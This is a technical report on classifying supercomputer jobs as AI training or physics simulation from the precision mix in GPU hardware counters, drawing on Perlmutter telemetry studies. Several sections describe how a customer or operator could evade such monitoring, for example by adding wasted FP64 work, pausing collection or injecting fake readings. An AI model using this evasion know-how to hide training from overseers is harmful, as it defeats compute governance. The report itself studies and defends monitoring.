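# Numerical precision as a way to tell AI training from physics simulation

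## Number formats and the problem of identifying a job

Many supercomputers that run physics simulations, such as models of the climate, the air around a wing or a reacting molecule, now also train AI models. Both kinds of job consist mostly of arithmetic on fractional numbers, but they tend to use different precision. Simulations have mostly kept about 16 decimal digits of every number, while AI training uses two or three, and lately fewer. Chips have separate circuits for some of these number formats, and hardware counters (registers on the chip that record events, such as the cycles in which a given circuit was busy) show which circuits a job uses. The operator of a shared machine or an outside inspector might therefore be able to tell a simulation from a training run without reading anyone's code or data. How well this works depends on why each kind of job uses the formats it does and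 how easily a user could switch.

### How a computer stores a number

Floating point is scientific notation in binary. Each number has a sign, a significand that holds its digits, and an exponent that sets its scale, and its value is ± significand × 2^exponent. The number 6.5 is 1.101 × 2², with the significand written in binary. Extra significand bits give more digits, and extra exponent bits widen the range between the smallest and largest numbers. Lemieux and Overton (2026), in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*, give a rule of thumb of about 0.3 decimal digits per significand bit, counting a leading 1 that the hardware does not need to store.

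| Format | Sign / exponent / stored significand bits | Decimal digits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1 / 11 / 52 | about 16 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | about 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | about 3 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 2 to 3 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8, layout E4M3 | 1 / 4 / 3 | about 1 | 448 |
| FP8, layout E5M2 | 1 / 5 / 2 | about 1 | 57,344 |
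| NVFP4 | 1 / 2 / 1 | less than 1 | 6, before scaling |
| INT8 | 8-bit whole number | about 2 | 127 |

NVFP4, a format from the chipmaker NVIDIA, stores each value in four bits, which can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Two scale factors make the format usable. Each block of 16 values shares one, stored in FP8, and the whole matrix shares another, stored in FP32, so one block can hold tiny numbers and the next large ones. INT8 has no exponent, so its values are evenly spaced, and it also relies on a scale factor stored separately.

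### Why simulations need many digits

Agullo, Anzt and colleagues (2026) write in *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* that computational science took FP32 and FP64 as its baseline for decades. They think that assumption no longer holds, though many applications still need the accuracy of FP64 because every operation rounds its result to the nearest number the format can hold, and a simulation starts each time step from the rounded result of the previous one.

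If a simulated body starts at 300 kelvin and warms by 0.00001 kelvin per time step, it should reach 400 kelvin after ten million steps. In FP32, neighbouring numbers near 300 are about 0.00003 apart, so 300.00001 rounds back to 300 at every step and the body stays at 300 kelvin. In FP64, they are about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ apart, and the final error stays below a millionth of a kelvin even if every rounding goes the same way.

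Real solvers show the same behaviour. *Effects of round-to-nearest and stochastic rounding in the numerical solution* (2020), a study of the heat equation in low precision, found that the rounding error grew as the time step shrank, until the solution stuck at its starting values. That is awkward, since a shorter step is the usual way to make a simulation more accurate. (Rounding up or down at random, with odds that depend on the distance, prevented the sticking.)

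Rounding errors accumulate even when no value gets stuck. In a stable scheme they grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, according to *A differentiable software suite for accelerated simulation of turbulent flows* (Agdestein and Sanderse, 2026). About three digits would then be lost over a million steps, which matters less in FP64 than in FP32. Fine grids lose digits in a different way, because a solver estimates a slope by subtracting the values at neighbouring grid points, and the closer the points, the more of the values' leading digits agree and cancel.

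Agdestein and Sanderse compared FP64, FP32 and FP16 on a swirling flow with a known exact solution, using grids of up to 2,048 points a side. In FP64 the error kept falling as they refined the grid. On a uniform grid, the FP32 error stopped falling at the finer resolutions, and FP16 gave large errors throughout. They call FP32 marginal but feasible for a typical case, so their result is stronger evidence that 16 bits are too few than that 64 are necessary.

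The argument for FP64 is stronger where a simulation has to solve large systems of linear equations. Some systems are ill-conditioned, meaning that a small error in the input can become a large error in the answer. The condition number κ bounds that magnification. *High-Accuracy Semi-Analytical Method for Solving the Problem of Electromagnetic Wave Scattering* (2026) states that the answer keeps about as many digits as the input had, minus log₁₀ κ. With κ = 10⁸, FP64 leaves eight digits and FP32 may leave none. The 13 × 13 Hilbert matrix, an extreme textbook example, has a condition number of about 10¹⁷, and *Fundamentals of Computing* (2024) notes that solving it in FP64 can lose every digit. The rule describes the worst case, and good programmers avoid such systems when they can, but this is not always possible. *A Comparison of Sparse Solvers for Severely Ill-Conditioned Linear Systems*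 (2024) covers such systems in geophysical simulation.

### Why neural networks get by with few

A neural network is a stack of layers, each with a large matrix of adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly runs data through the layers, measures the error (the loss), calculates how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient), and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

Lemieux and Overton offer two reasons why neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers. The calculation is simple, nearly all multiplication and addition. A network's output also depends on large collections of data, so no single value matters much. In an image, for example, the exact colour of one pixel matters less than the change in colour across a patch. Their toy example, a two-layer network that decides whether a number from 0 to 15 is a Fibonacci number, gets all sixteen right with every parameter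 in a 4-bit format. Training can also partly correct for rounding errors, because each cycle measures the loss of the network with those errors included.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) compares two versions of a 12-billion-parameter language model, each trained on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words). One was trained mainly in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and the other in FP8. On MMLU-Pro, a test with questions from many subjects, the NVFP4 version scored 62.58% and the FP8 version 62.62%. The NVFP4 version's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 version's for most of the run but ended slightly more than 1.5% worse, and its coding scores were slightly lower. Because the comparison is with FP8, it does not measure how much performance 4-bit training loses relative to FP32.

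NVIDIA kept parts of its 4-bit training run in higher precision. Training diverged when all the linear layers (the layers that multiply by a weight matrix) were in 4-bit form, so NVIDIA kept 16% of them in BF16. It kept the main copy of the weights, the accumulated gradients and the optimizer's running statistics in FP32.

The main copy, usually called the master weights, exists for the same reason that the warming body needed FP64. Suppose a weight is 1 and an update should add 0.001. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.008, so the sum rounds back to 1 and the update is lost, however often it is repeated. To avoid this, training keeps the weights in FP32, adds the updates there, and makes a lower-precision copy for the heavy arithmetic. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, trained a Mandarin speech recogniser with and without an FP32 master copy. The model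 with the master copy matched training in full FP32, but updating FP16 weights directly caused an 80% relative loss of accuracy. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that short fine-tuning runs with large updates often work in BF16 alone.

A number format can have too little range as well as too few digits. In FP16 any value below 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, becomes zero, and many gradients are that small. One of the object detectors that Narang and colleagues trained diverged until they multiplied the loss by 8, which brought the gradients back into range. BF16 has about one digit less than FP16 but the same exponent range as FP32, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out that it therefore doesn't need this scaling.

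A training run mixes number formats even when its main format is very narrow, but no part of NVIDIA's recipe requires FP64.

### Vector units, tensor cores and matrix multiplication

A chip can reveal both the number format a job uses and the kind of circuit that does the arithmetic. A vector unit applies one operation to many separate numbers, for instance by adding sixteen pairs in one step. A tensor core, which other vendors call a matrix core or matrix engine, multiplies two small matrices in one step. NVIDIA's first tensor cores, in its Volta chips of 2017, multiplied pairs of 4 × 4 matrices, which takes 64 multiplications per pair. They took FP16 inputs and could add up the products in FP32.

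Low precision keeps such units small. According to Lemieux and Overton, the number of logic gates in a multiplier grows with the square of the significand's length, and by that rule an FP64 multiplier needs about 44 times as many as a BF16 one. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) lists peak FP16 rates for NVIDIA's H200 chip of 989 trillion operations per second on the tensor cores and 134 trillion on the vector units. The tensor cores can also run FP64, at a peak of 67 trillion operations per second, against 33.5 trillion on the vector units. A busy tensor core may therefore be running FP64, and a counter that lumps all tensor work together would not show which format a job uses.

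Tensor cores are designed to speed up general matrix multiplication (GEMM), which multiplies matrix A by matrix B and adds the result to matrix C. The FP64 version is called DGEMM. For n × n matrices, this takes n³ multiply-and-add operations on only 3n² numbers. The larger the matrices, the more arithmetic the chip does for each number it fetches from memory, and fetching is slower and uses more energy than the arithmetic.

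Training is mostly matrix multiplication (GEMM). Each layer multiplies a matrix of incoming values, with a row for each token in the batch, by its weight matrix. The backward pass needs two more products of the same size, one to find the gradients of the incoming values and one to find those of the weights. In a layer 4,000 numbers wide, each output takes 4,000 multiplications, while the steps before and after the product take only a handful of operations per number. The master-weight update also takes little compute, because it touches each weight once per cycle, whereas the matrix products use each weight again for every token.

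*Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) compared operation counts with running time in one layer of BERT, an early language model. Matrix products and closely related calculations made up 99.80% of the operations but only 61.0% of the running time, because much of the remaining work waits on memory. Anyone who reads counters has to know whether they measure operations or time, because the same job would look like almost pure matrix multiplication by operation count but much more mixed by time.

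Simulations also differ from AI training in how much matrix multiplication they do, at least in older data. In *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing*, Domke, Vatai and colleagues (2020) profiled 77 standard benchmarks for scientific machines and found that only ten used GEMM (general matrix multiplication) or libraries for dense linear algebra. A machine that divided its time equally among the 77 would spend about 3.5% of it in GEMM. Some codes spent much more, including the physics code Laghos at 41% and the chemistry code NTChem at 26%, so a large share of matrix multiplication is not enough to identify a job as AI.

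### The question for a shared machine

Dongarra and colleagues observe that the same systems often run both kinds of application. If a government restricts AI training above a certain size but leaves simulation alone, the operator of a large shared machine has to know which jobs the rule covers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that scientific computing sometimes runs on AI accelerators too, so the type of chip is not enough to identify a job. Size helps more. The operator can ignore a job on a few dozen chips, because it could not complete a very large training run in any reasonable time.

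The proposal is to classify the remaining big jobs by their precision mix, the share of a job's arithmetic done in each number format. Arithmetic mostly in FP64 would suggest a simulation, and large matrix products mostly in BF16 or FP8 would suggest training. Either inference can be wrong, for instance because of FP64 emulation, which uses many low-precision operations to reach FP64 accuracy. How much such errors matter depends on who has a reason to mislead whom.

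An honest user declares what the job is, and the precision mix serves to catch mistakes and missing declarations. The test has to work on jobs as people ordinarily write them, but not on jobs written to defeat it. It must still be fairly accurate. Heim and colleagues warn that an error rate of 5% may be too high when an error can mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator, and they recommend a follow-up inquiry wherever the classification is doubtful.

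A customer who rents time on the machine may want to hide a training run from the operator. The customer chooses the code, and therefore the number formats, and could add pointless FP64 work to change the mix. The operator still owns the chips and can read their counters. Heim and colleagues expect that customers could alter their jobs to escape some forms of monitoring, though this would probably reduce performance. They compare this with bank customers who split one transaction into several to stay under a reporting threshold. Evidence about ordinary jobs is of limited use against a customer who does this. One also needs to know how much the disguise slows the training run and whether the operator would notice the wasted work.

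The operator may also be the one hiding something, for example from an outside verifier under an agreement between states, which makes the problem much harder. The operator controls the machines, the monitoring software and the logs, so it could hand over readings from another job or leave out part of the machine. The verifier has to establish that the readings are genuine and cover every chip before relying on the precision mix. A state may also accept a loss of speed that no paying tenant would.

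## What hardware counters report about precision

Operators of NVIDIA GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training and in many simulations) can measure the precision mix with the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which reads hardware counters continuously across a cluster. DCGM measures how busy each type of arithmetic circuit is, not how many operations it completes, so operators have to convert the readings before comparing amounts of work in different number formats.

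### The basic fields

A GPU contains many identical blocks called multiprocessors (108 in NVIDIA's A100), each with its own vector units and tensor cores. NVIDIA calls the circuit that carries out one type of instruction a pipe, and DCGM has a numbered field for each type of pipe. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the guide to these measurements, defines a field's value as the fraction of clock cycles in which the pipe was active, averaged over an interval. DCGM takes a reading once a second by default and can do so as often as every 100 milliseconds.

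| Field | Active when | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 (1006) | the FP64 pipe is working | may miss FP64 work on tensor cores |
| FP32 (1007) | the FP32 pipe is working | includes integer arithmetic |
| FP16 (1008) | the FP16 vector pipe is working | excludes FP16 work on tensor cores |
| Tensor (1004) | any tensor pipe is working | merges all number formats |
| Memory (1005) | data moves to or from the GPU's memory | tops out at about 0.8 in practice |

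A value of 1 means that a pipe is running at its maximum rate, which differs between pipes. On NVIDIA's Volta chips, the FP64 pipe reaches 1 with an instruction every four cycles, and a tensor pipe with one every two cycles. Because each value is an average, different patterns of activity can produce the same number. Over one second, a reading of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors were fully busy the whole time, or that all of them were for 200 milliseconds.

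The FP64 field is the most useful for recognising a conventional simulation, since ordinary training does not need FP64. The FP32 field is weaker evidence because integer operations also raise it. Programs use integers to count loops and work out memory addresses, so almost any job can raise the field without doing FP32 arithmetic. DCGM now has a separate integer field (1016), but NVIDIA does not explain how to subtract it from the FP32 field.

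NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, the reference list for DCGM, states that the FP16 field excludes HMMA, the half-precision matrix work that tensor cores do. An FP16 training run could therefore use the tensor cores heavily while the FP16 field stays close to zero, which makes the field easy to misread.

The general tensor field has the opposite problem because it can include FP64 work. A chemistry code that spends its time on DGEMM may therefore look like a training run. NVIDIA's guide mentions only half-precision and integer matrix work for this field, while its reference list includes any tensor pipe.

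Memory activity doesn't indicate which number formats a job uses, but it helps explain low values on other counters. If memory is busy and every arithmetic pipe is mostly idle, the job is probably waiting for data. Many simulations behave this way, and so do the parts of AI training between matrix products.

### From activity to operations

Multiplying a pipe's activity by its peak rate gives an estimate of the operations it performs each second, and multiplying by time gives a total:

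operations ≈ activity × peak rate × time

Dongarra and colleagues give the H200's peak rates as 989 trillion FP16 tensor operations per second and 33.5 trillion FP64 vector operations per second. Suppose that over one hour its counters show FP64 activity of 0.60 and FP16 tensor activity of 0.05. The FP64 pipe performs about 0.60 × 33.5 = 20 trillion operations per second, and the tensor cores perform about 0.05 × 989 = 49 trillion. The FP64 pipe is active for twelve times as many cycles, but 71% of the operations are in FP16.

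Anyone who sets a rule for sorting jobs therefore has to choose between busy time and operations. Busy time better shows what this job is mainly doing. Operations are the natural unit for a legal threshold. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites one such threshold, from a former US executive order that until January 2025 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. By the formula above, 10,000 H200s with tensor activity of 0.40 would take about 290 days to reach that threshold.

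The formula tends to overestimate. NVIDIA published a test in which a load generator ran FP16 matrix products on an A100 and measured its own speed at about 253 trillion operations per second, while DCGM reported tensor activity of 0.93. The A100's advertised peak is 312 trillion, so the formula gives 290 trillion, about 15% too high. The most likely explanation is that the chip was running below the top clock speed, which the advertised peak assumes.

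Errors can be larger on the vector pipes. A fused multiply-add counts as two operations in peak rates, so a pipe that only adds can be fully active at half its peak rate. A vector instruction also handles 32 numbers at once and occupies the pipe for just as long when the program needs only a few of the results.

Idle time distorts the readings too, because a GPU slows its clock when idle. If a chip works for 30 seconds at 1,980 million cycles per second and then idles for 30 seconds at 345 million, it is busy for half the time but for 85% of the clock cycles. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in GPM, a newer NVIDIA interface that provides similar measurements. It compared GPM's readings with those of Nsight Compute, a detailed profiler for developers, on a chemistry code and two sets of standard benchmarks.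 For two general measures of multiprocessor activity, the raw readings differed by an average of 28 and 9 percentage points. Correcting for clock speed reduced the differences to 2.3 and 1.0 points.

They did not run the same comparison for individual number formats, but they saw signs that tensor readings also depend on the clock. Clock error should affect the precision mix less than the totals. If DCGM reads two pipes over the same interval, both values contain the same clock error, and dividing one by the other cancels it.

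Newer versions of DCGM can avoid this problem because they keep running totals of active cycles for the FP64, FP32, FP16 and tensor pipes (fields 1084 to 1096). Subtracting an earlier total from a later one gives the active cycles in between, regardless of clock speed. An operator can multiply these by the operations a pipe performs per cycle to estimate the number of operations. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* lists running totals among the values an operator can send to an ordinary monitoring database. It also matches old field names to new ones, since NVIDIA has renamed many of the fields. The field numbers have stayed the same, so monitoring rules should use those.

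### Gaps in the readings

Some GPUs cannot measure all the pipes at the same time. On NVIDIA's T4, DCGM can read the tensor and FP32 fields together, but it has to measure FP64 and FP16 in separate turns. To report all four, DCGM switches between them and estimates each from samples. That should work well for a job that does the same work for hours. A job that alternates quickly between FP64 and tensor work is harder to measure, because DCGM may be sampling the wrong pipe at the wrong moment. The two values also no longer cover the same cycles, so clock errors may not cancel. Sampling faster does not help, because DCGM then returns zeros while it switches, according to NVIDIA.

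NVIDIA's *DCGM Release Notes* for version 3.3 describe another known source of false zeros. On the V100, an older chip, readings may drop to zero after a while if two or more programs are using it. A false zero in the FP64 field would make a simulation look more like training, so an operator should check a suspicious zero against power use or general activity before drawing any conclusion.

Reading the counters requires administrator rights, which helps on a shared supercomputer, where the operator has those rights and ordinary users do not. When a cloud customer rents whole machines and installs its own operating system, the customer controls the software that reads the counters, and the operator may have no access to them without the customer's cooperation.

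Developer profilers also create gaps in the data. Nsight Compute and similar tools need the same counters as DCGM, so NVIDIA recommends pausing DCGM while they run. The pause affects every GPU under the same DCGM process, and the counter fields stay blank until someone resumes DCGM's collection. Performance engineers have good reasons to use these tools, so a blank hour does not prove concealment. But an operator who relies on the precision mix would have to limit such pauses and ask for an explanation of each one. GPM may avoid the problem, because Wassermann and colleagues saw no interference between GPM and either DCGM or the Nsight tools.

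### Separate counters for tensor formats

Recent chips have additional fields that divide tensor activity by instruction type, which can separate FP64 from low-precision work. The fields' names are cryptic, though, and published explanations of them differ.

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, which documents a monitoring service that uses these fields, explains three of them. The *DCGM Metrics Reference* from the Kempner Institute, an AI research institute at Harvard University, gives labels for five. It accompanies KempnerPulse, the institute's dashboard, which also sorts jobs into types.

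| Field | NVIDIA's explanation | Kempner Institute's label |
|---|---|---|
| HMMA (1014) | FP16 and BF16 | FP16 and BF16 |
| IMMA (1013) | integers | INT8 |
| DFMA (1015) | FP64 | FP64 |
| DMMA (1087, a running total) | no format given | TF32 and FP32 |
| QMMA | absent from fields 1001 to 1096 | FP8 |

The label for DFMA agrees with NVIDIA's own account, but labeling DMMA as TF32 is doubtful. TF32 is an NVIDIA format with the range of FP32 but only about three decimal digits of precision, and nothing in NVIDIA's field list connects it to DMMA. The D in DFMA stands for double precision, so DMMA more likely refers to FP64 matrix work. If the TF32 label is wrong, someone relying on it could count an FP64 simulation as probable AI work.

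It is unclear why NVIDIA has running totals for both DFMA and DMMA, and how FP64 work is divided between them. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists DFMA but not DMMA among its profiling fields. An operator can find out what each total counts on a particular chip by running the same large matrix product in FP64 and then in TF32, and watching which totals rise.

The same kind of test would help with FP8. Its lack of a documented field is more serious because AI developers increasingly train in FP8 and 4-bit formats. FP8 work should raise the general tensor field. If the HMMA, IMMA and FP64 fields stay low, the remaining tensor activity is probably FP8 or narrower. But some chips may count FP8 instructions under HMMA, and NVIDIA's descriptions do not rule this out. Confusing FP8 with BF16 does little harm when separating training from simulation, since both point towards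 AI, but confusing either with FP64 would matter much more.

High IMMA activity does not by itself show that a job is AI. NVIDIA associates IMMA with running trained AI models in integer formats, but FP64 emulation can also use INT8 matrix products.

Not every GPU has these fields. The T4 has only the general tensor field. According to Kempner Institute documentation, the HMMA field is available starting with Hopper and Ada, two chip generations from 2022. GPM also requires Hopper or later. It reports separate shares of tensor work for integer, half precision and double precision, but not for FP8. NVIDIA advises operators to query each GPU for its supported fields, because support may differ between generations.

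### The cost of measuring

Continuous monitoring is practical only if it barely slows the machine. NVIDIA describes DCGM's overhead as low but gives no figure. GPM has worked at moderate scale. Wassermann and colleagues used it to collect readings every minute for four weeks from 52 production nodes with four H100 GPUs each, but they did not report how much, if at all, this slowed users' jobs.

Profiling individual kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another, slows a job far more. WAVE, a monitoring system that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses Nsight Compute to read 24 counters for each kernel. According to Rahman and Tajdari, this adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. That would be far too slow for a training run of several months. An operator could still profile a short sample of a suspicious job, if the sample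 is typical of the rest.

Every NVIDIA GPU since 2016 provides nine basic readings, including power, temperature, memory use and general utilisation. Rahman and Tajdari found that reading them once a second caused no measurable slowdown. None of the nine distinguishes FP64 from BF16, so their result does not show that precision can be monitored without a slowdown. DCGM cannot attribute activity to a particular instruction or line of code, as kernel profiling can, but measuring the precision mix doesn't require that detail.

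### Chips from other makers

Hardware counters on AMD's data-centre GPUs count matrix operations directly, in units of 512, so an operator does not have to estimate them from activity. They keep separate counts for INT8, FP16, BF16, FP32 and FP64. Intel's server processors count completed floating-point instructions, with separate counts for FP32 and FP64 and for different vector widths.

Telling AI training from simulation by precision is harder on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The standard monitoring for cloud customers shows overall use of the matrix units and memory but does not break it down by number format. TPUs also have no native FP64, so a simulation that needs FP64 has to emulate it, and a lack of FP64 activity on a TPU is not evidence of AI training. A rule written for NVIDIA's counter fields would need a separate version for each chipmaker.

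### Readings that an outsider can trust

Operators can usually trust DCGM's output when monitoring their own machines, but an outside verifier has to consider that the operator could have substituted readings or left some out. DCGM also has a test command that, according to NVIDIA, accepts "injectable fields", meaning that a user can insert chosen values. This is a normal feature for testing alarms, but it shows that a reading alone is weak evidence of what the hardware did.

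Rahman and Tajdari set out two minimum guarantees for monitoring an operator who may cheat. The operator must not be able to switch off the readings or alter them in the hardware, and must not be able to feed fake readings into the verifier's channel. They think software alone cannot provide either guarantee, so the chip must include hardware support.

Each GPU could sign its readings with a secret key that the operator cannot extract. The verifier would send a fresh random number with every request, and the GPU would include it in the signed reply so that the operator could not reuse an old reply. Running totals suit this scheme better than one-second averages because two signed totals a week apart cover all the work in between, so the operator could not hide a training run by pausing the monitor for a night. The chip would also have to record every reset of its totals. Even then, the signatures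 would cover only the GPUs that the verifier knows about, so the verifier would also need a reliable inventory of the chips.

NVIDIA already collects much of the relevant data through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for machines that their owners enrol. NVIDIA lists readings for the FP64, FP32, FP16, integer, general tensor, HMMA, IMMA and DFMA fields. The service also records memory activity, power use, traffic between GPUs, and each GPU's serial number and unique identifier. These data would be enough to estimate a precision mix for every enrolled GPU and to match the readings against an inventory.

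The stated purposes of Fleet Intelligence are maintenance, capacity planning and performance tuning. NVIDIA doesn't mention a signature on the counter readings in its description of the data, and the program that collects the readings runs inside the operator's system. Fleet Intelligence could help an honest operator keep records across a large fleet, but a verifier who suspects the operator would still need proof that the readings came unaltered from the chips.

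## The case for sorting jobs by precision

An operator that trusts its own machine's counters has a good argument for using them to sort jobs. Simulations tend to do much of their arithmetic in FP64, while AI training does almost none. Switching a training run to FP64 would make it many times slower, so developers have a strong reason not to do it.

The data are also easy to get. Perlmutter, a supercomputer at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), already records these counters on its GPU nodes, and its users cannot change the sampling rate. NVIDIA's cluster manager, Run:ai, shows FP16, FP32, FP64 and tensor activity once an administrator enables these metrics, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*.

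Heim and colleagues list precision counters among the signals a cloud provider could use, and expect the counters to separate AI from most scientific computing. They think a customer could fool the counters by giving up a moderate amount of efficiency, but would have to give up substantially more to disguise a training run's power draw. These are judgements rather than measurements. They also note that providers rarely collect such detailed data on individual customers, and would have to describe the practice in their terms of service.

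### What a training run would lose in FP64

An H200's tensor cores have a peak rate about 15 times higher in FP16 than in FP64. A training run that takes three months in 16-bit arithmetic would take more than three and a half years in FP64 on the same chips, if both ran at the same fraction of their peak. An FP64 number also needs four times as much memory as a 16-bit one. FP64 arithmetic uses more energy too. Lemieux and Overton list 210 femtojoules for a BF16 multiplication and 1,310 for an FP32 one on 7-nanometre chips, and FP64 needs an even larger multiplier circuit.

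Developers are moving further away from FP64. Hao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models*, report that BF16 and FP8 now underpin many training recipes, and that AMD's chips support FP8 matrix work as well as NVIDIA's. Published accounts of individual models show how far the shift has gone:

- **BF16.** Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025), a model with about a trillion parameters, describes storing some intermediate values in FP8 but keeping the arithmetic out of FP8, because early tests raised concerns about quality.
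- **FP8.** DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the matrix products in DeepSeek-V3 (2024). In tests on two smaller models, its technical report puts the loss within 0.25% of BF16's.
- **NVFP4.** NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super (2026) in the same 4-bit format as its earlier 12-billion-parameter test model.

The developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their number formats, so these examples may not be typical of the largest runs.

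Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, measured the speed and training loss of 4-bit training on an 8-billion-parameter model of the Llama 3 family, using up to 160 billion tokens. In BF16, each GPU processed 18,800 tokens per second. NVIDIA's NVFP4 software reached 27,600, and the fastest of Hu's methods reached 37,900, about twice the BF16 speed. The final training loss was between 0.87% and 2.11% higher than in BF16, depending on the method. The method with the lowest loss kept the last four blocks of the network in BF16 and ran at 27,100 tokens per second. The methods ranked differently on other tests, so training loss alone is not enough to identify the best one. These results come from one researcher's work on a small model, but they show how much speed a developer can gain by using narrower numbers.

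For all their differences, these formats have one thing in common: they leave the FP64 circuits with almost nothing to do.

### A month of work on Perlmutter

The best evidence that simulations look different comes from Perlmutter. Austin, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *System-Wide Roofline Profiling*, collected DCGM readings from its A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory throughout July 2024. The data cover over 135,000 jobs on a machine whose users run more than 650 applications. They estimated the number of operations from each pipe's activity and peak rate:

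| Pipe | Assumed peak (trillion operations per second) | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 19.5 | 35.9% |
| FP64 vector | 9.7 | 33.4% |
| Tensor, taken to be FP64 | 19.5 | 30.2% |
| FP16 vector | 78 | 0.5% |

They concluded that about two thirds of the machine's arithmetic was in FP64 and most of the rest in FP32.

They had checked the counters against two test programs and found them highly accurate, except that in about 15% of samples every arithmetic counter read zero while the test program was running steadily. They discarded all such samples, although some may have been correct readings from jobs waiting for data. Because the fault affects all the pipes at once, it should distort the totals more than the precision mix.

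Austin and colleagues also ran four benchmark programs, two of which have two parts, on four GPUs each:

| Program | What it computes | Arithmetic observed |
|---|---|---|
| MILC, both parts | interactions of subatomic particles | FP32, FP64 vector, tensor |
| BerkeleyGW Epsilon | electronic structure of materials | FP64 vector, tensor |
| BerkeleyGW Sigma | electronic structure of materials | FP64 vector |
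| LAMMPS | motion of atoms and molecules | FP32, FP64 vector |
| DeepCAM | trains a neural network to recognise weather patterns | FP16 vector, FP32, tensor |

DeepCAM, the only AI program, was also the only program that used FP16 and no FP64. A rule that classified programs as AI if they used no FP64 would have sorted every program correctly. This result is encouraging, but one AI program is too few to show how often the rule would fail. The study also reports no benchmark activity levels that an operator could use to set a threshold.

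Tensor activity alone would not have identified DeepCAM as AI training, because the simulations MILC and BerkeleyGW Epsilon also use the tensor cores. Austin and colleagues labelled DeepCAM's tensor work as FP16 and the simulations' as FP64 because they knew what the programs were.

### The format of the tensor work

They had no such knowledge about the month's jobs, and the DCGM field they used combines all tensor formats. Their conclusion about the whole machine therefore depends on their inference that the tensor work was mostly FP64.

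The inference matters because an A100's tensor cores reach 312 trillion operations per second in FP16 or BF16, sixteen times their FP64 rate. If all the tensor work was in one of these formats, the same activity represents sixteen times as many operations. The tensor entry rises from 30.2 to about 483, and the total from 100 to 553:

| Pipe | Share of active time | Share of operations if tensor work is FP64 | Share of operations if tensor work is FP16 or BF16 |
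|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 vector | 50% | 33.4% | 6.0% |
| FP32 | 27% | 35.9% | 6.5% |
| Tensor | 23% | 30.2% | 87.4% |
| FP16 vector | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Low-precision work would then make up about 87% of the operations on a machine that the study describes as dominated by FP64. The true share is probably between the two extremes, but a small amount of AI work would be enough to change the conclusion. If 19% of the tensor cores' active time went on 16-bit work, half of the machine's operations would be low-precision.

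Austin and colleagues calculated each share of operations by multiplying active time by a peak rate. Dividing by the same rate recovers the shares of active time, so these do not depend on the inference. The FP64 vector pipe accounts for half the active time whatever the tensor cores were doing, so Perlmutter's users clearly rely on FP64, even if the share of operations is uncertain.

Austin and colleagues defend the inference by pointing out that the FP16 vector pipe did far too little work to match the tensor activity. This test would be reasonable for programs like DeepCAM, which used both, but it is poor for training in BF16. AI frameworks commonly do the steps between matrix products in FP32, even when they store the values in BF16. NVIDIA's specifications also give the A100's vector units a peak of 39 trillion operations per second in BF16, half the FP16 rate, which suggests that BF16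 instructions may not use the FP16 pipe at all. A BF16 training run would therefore probably raise the tensor and FP32 readings and leave the FP16 reading near zero.

They add that TF32 and integer matrix products are presumably rare in simulation. That may be true, but it assumes the jobs are simulations, which is what a classifier has to determine. They also accept that a program could use mixed-precision matrix routines without any FP16 vector work, though they doubt this is widespread. It is likely to be common among AI programs, because the frameworks call such routines automatically.

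### Evidence from individual jobs

A later study of the same machine helps because it looks at jobs individually. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Austin and colleagues (2026) examined 75,703 jobs from March 2025. They excluded staff accounts, jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs that barely used the GPUs. They counted a pipe as used if its average activity over the job reached a small threshold, usually 0.005.

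| Pipes used | Jobs | Share of jobs | Mean GPU utilisation | Likely type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 only | 33,675 | 44% | 36% | simulation |
| Tensor and FP64 | 13,721 | 18% | 50% | depends on the tensor format |
| FP32 only | 4,485 | 6% | 34% | unclear |
| Tensor only | 4,463 | 6% | 20% | probably AI |
| Tensor and FP32 | 2,694 | 4% | 46% | probably AI |
| Other combinations, or none | 16,665 | 22% | not given | unclear |

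The last column is an interpretation, since the study did not record what each job was for. About 65% of the jobs that used tensor cores also used the FP64 vector pipe, which supports the idea that much of the tensor work was FP64. But 7,157 jobs used tensor cores without notable FP64 activity, and only 178 jobs used the FP16 pipe. At least some of the 7,157 were probably AI jobs that the FP16 counter missed. Some may have been simulations. Cankur and colleagues warn that a job can appear tensor-only when its other activity falls just below the threshold.

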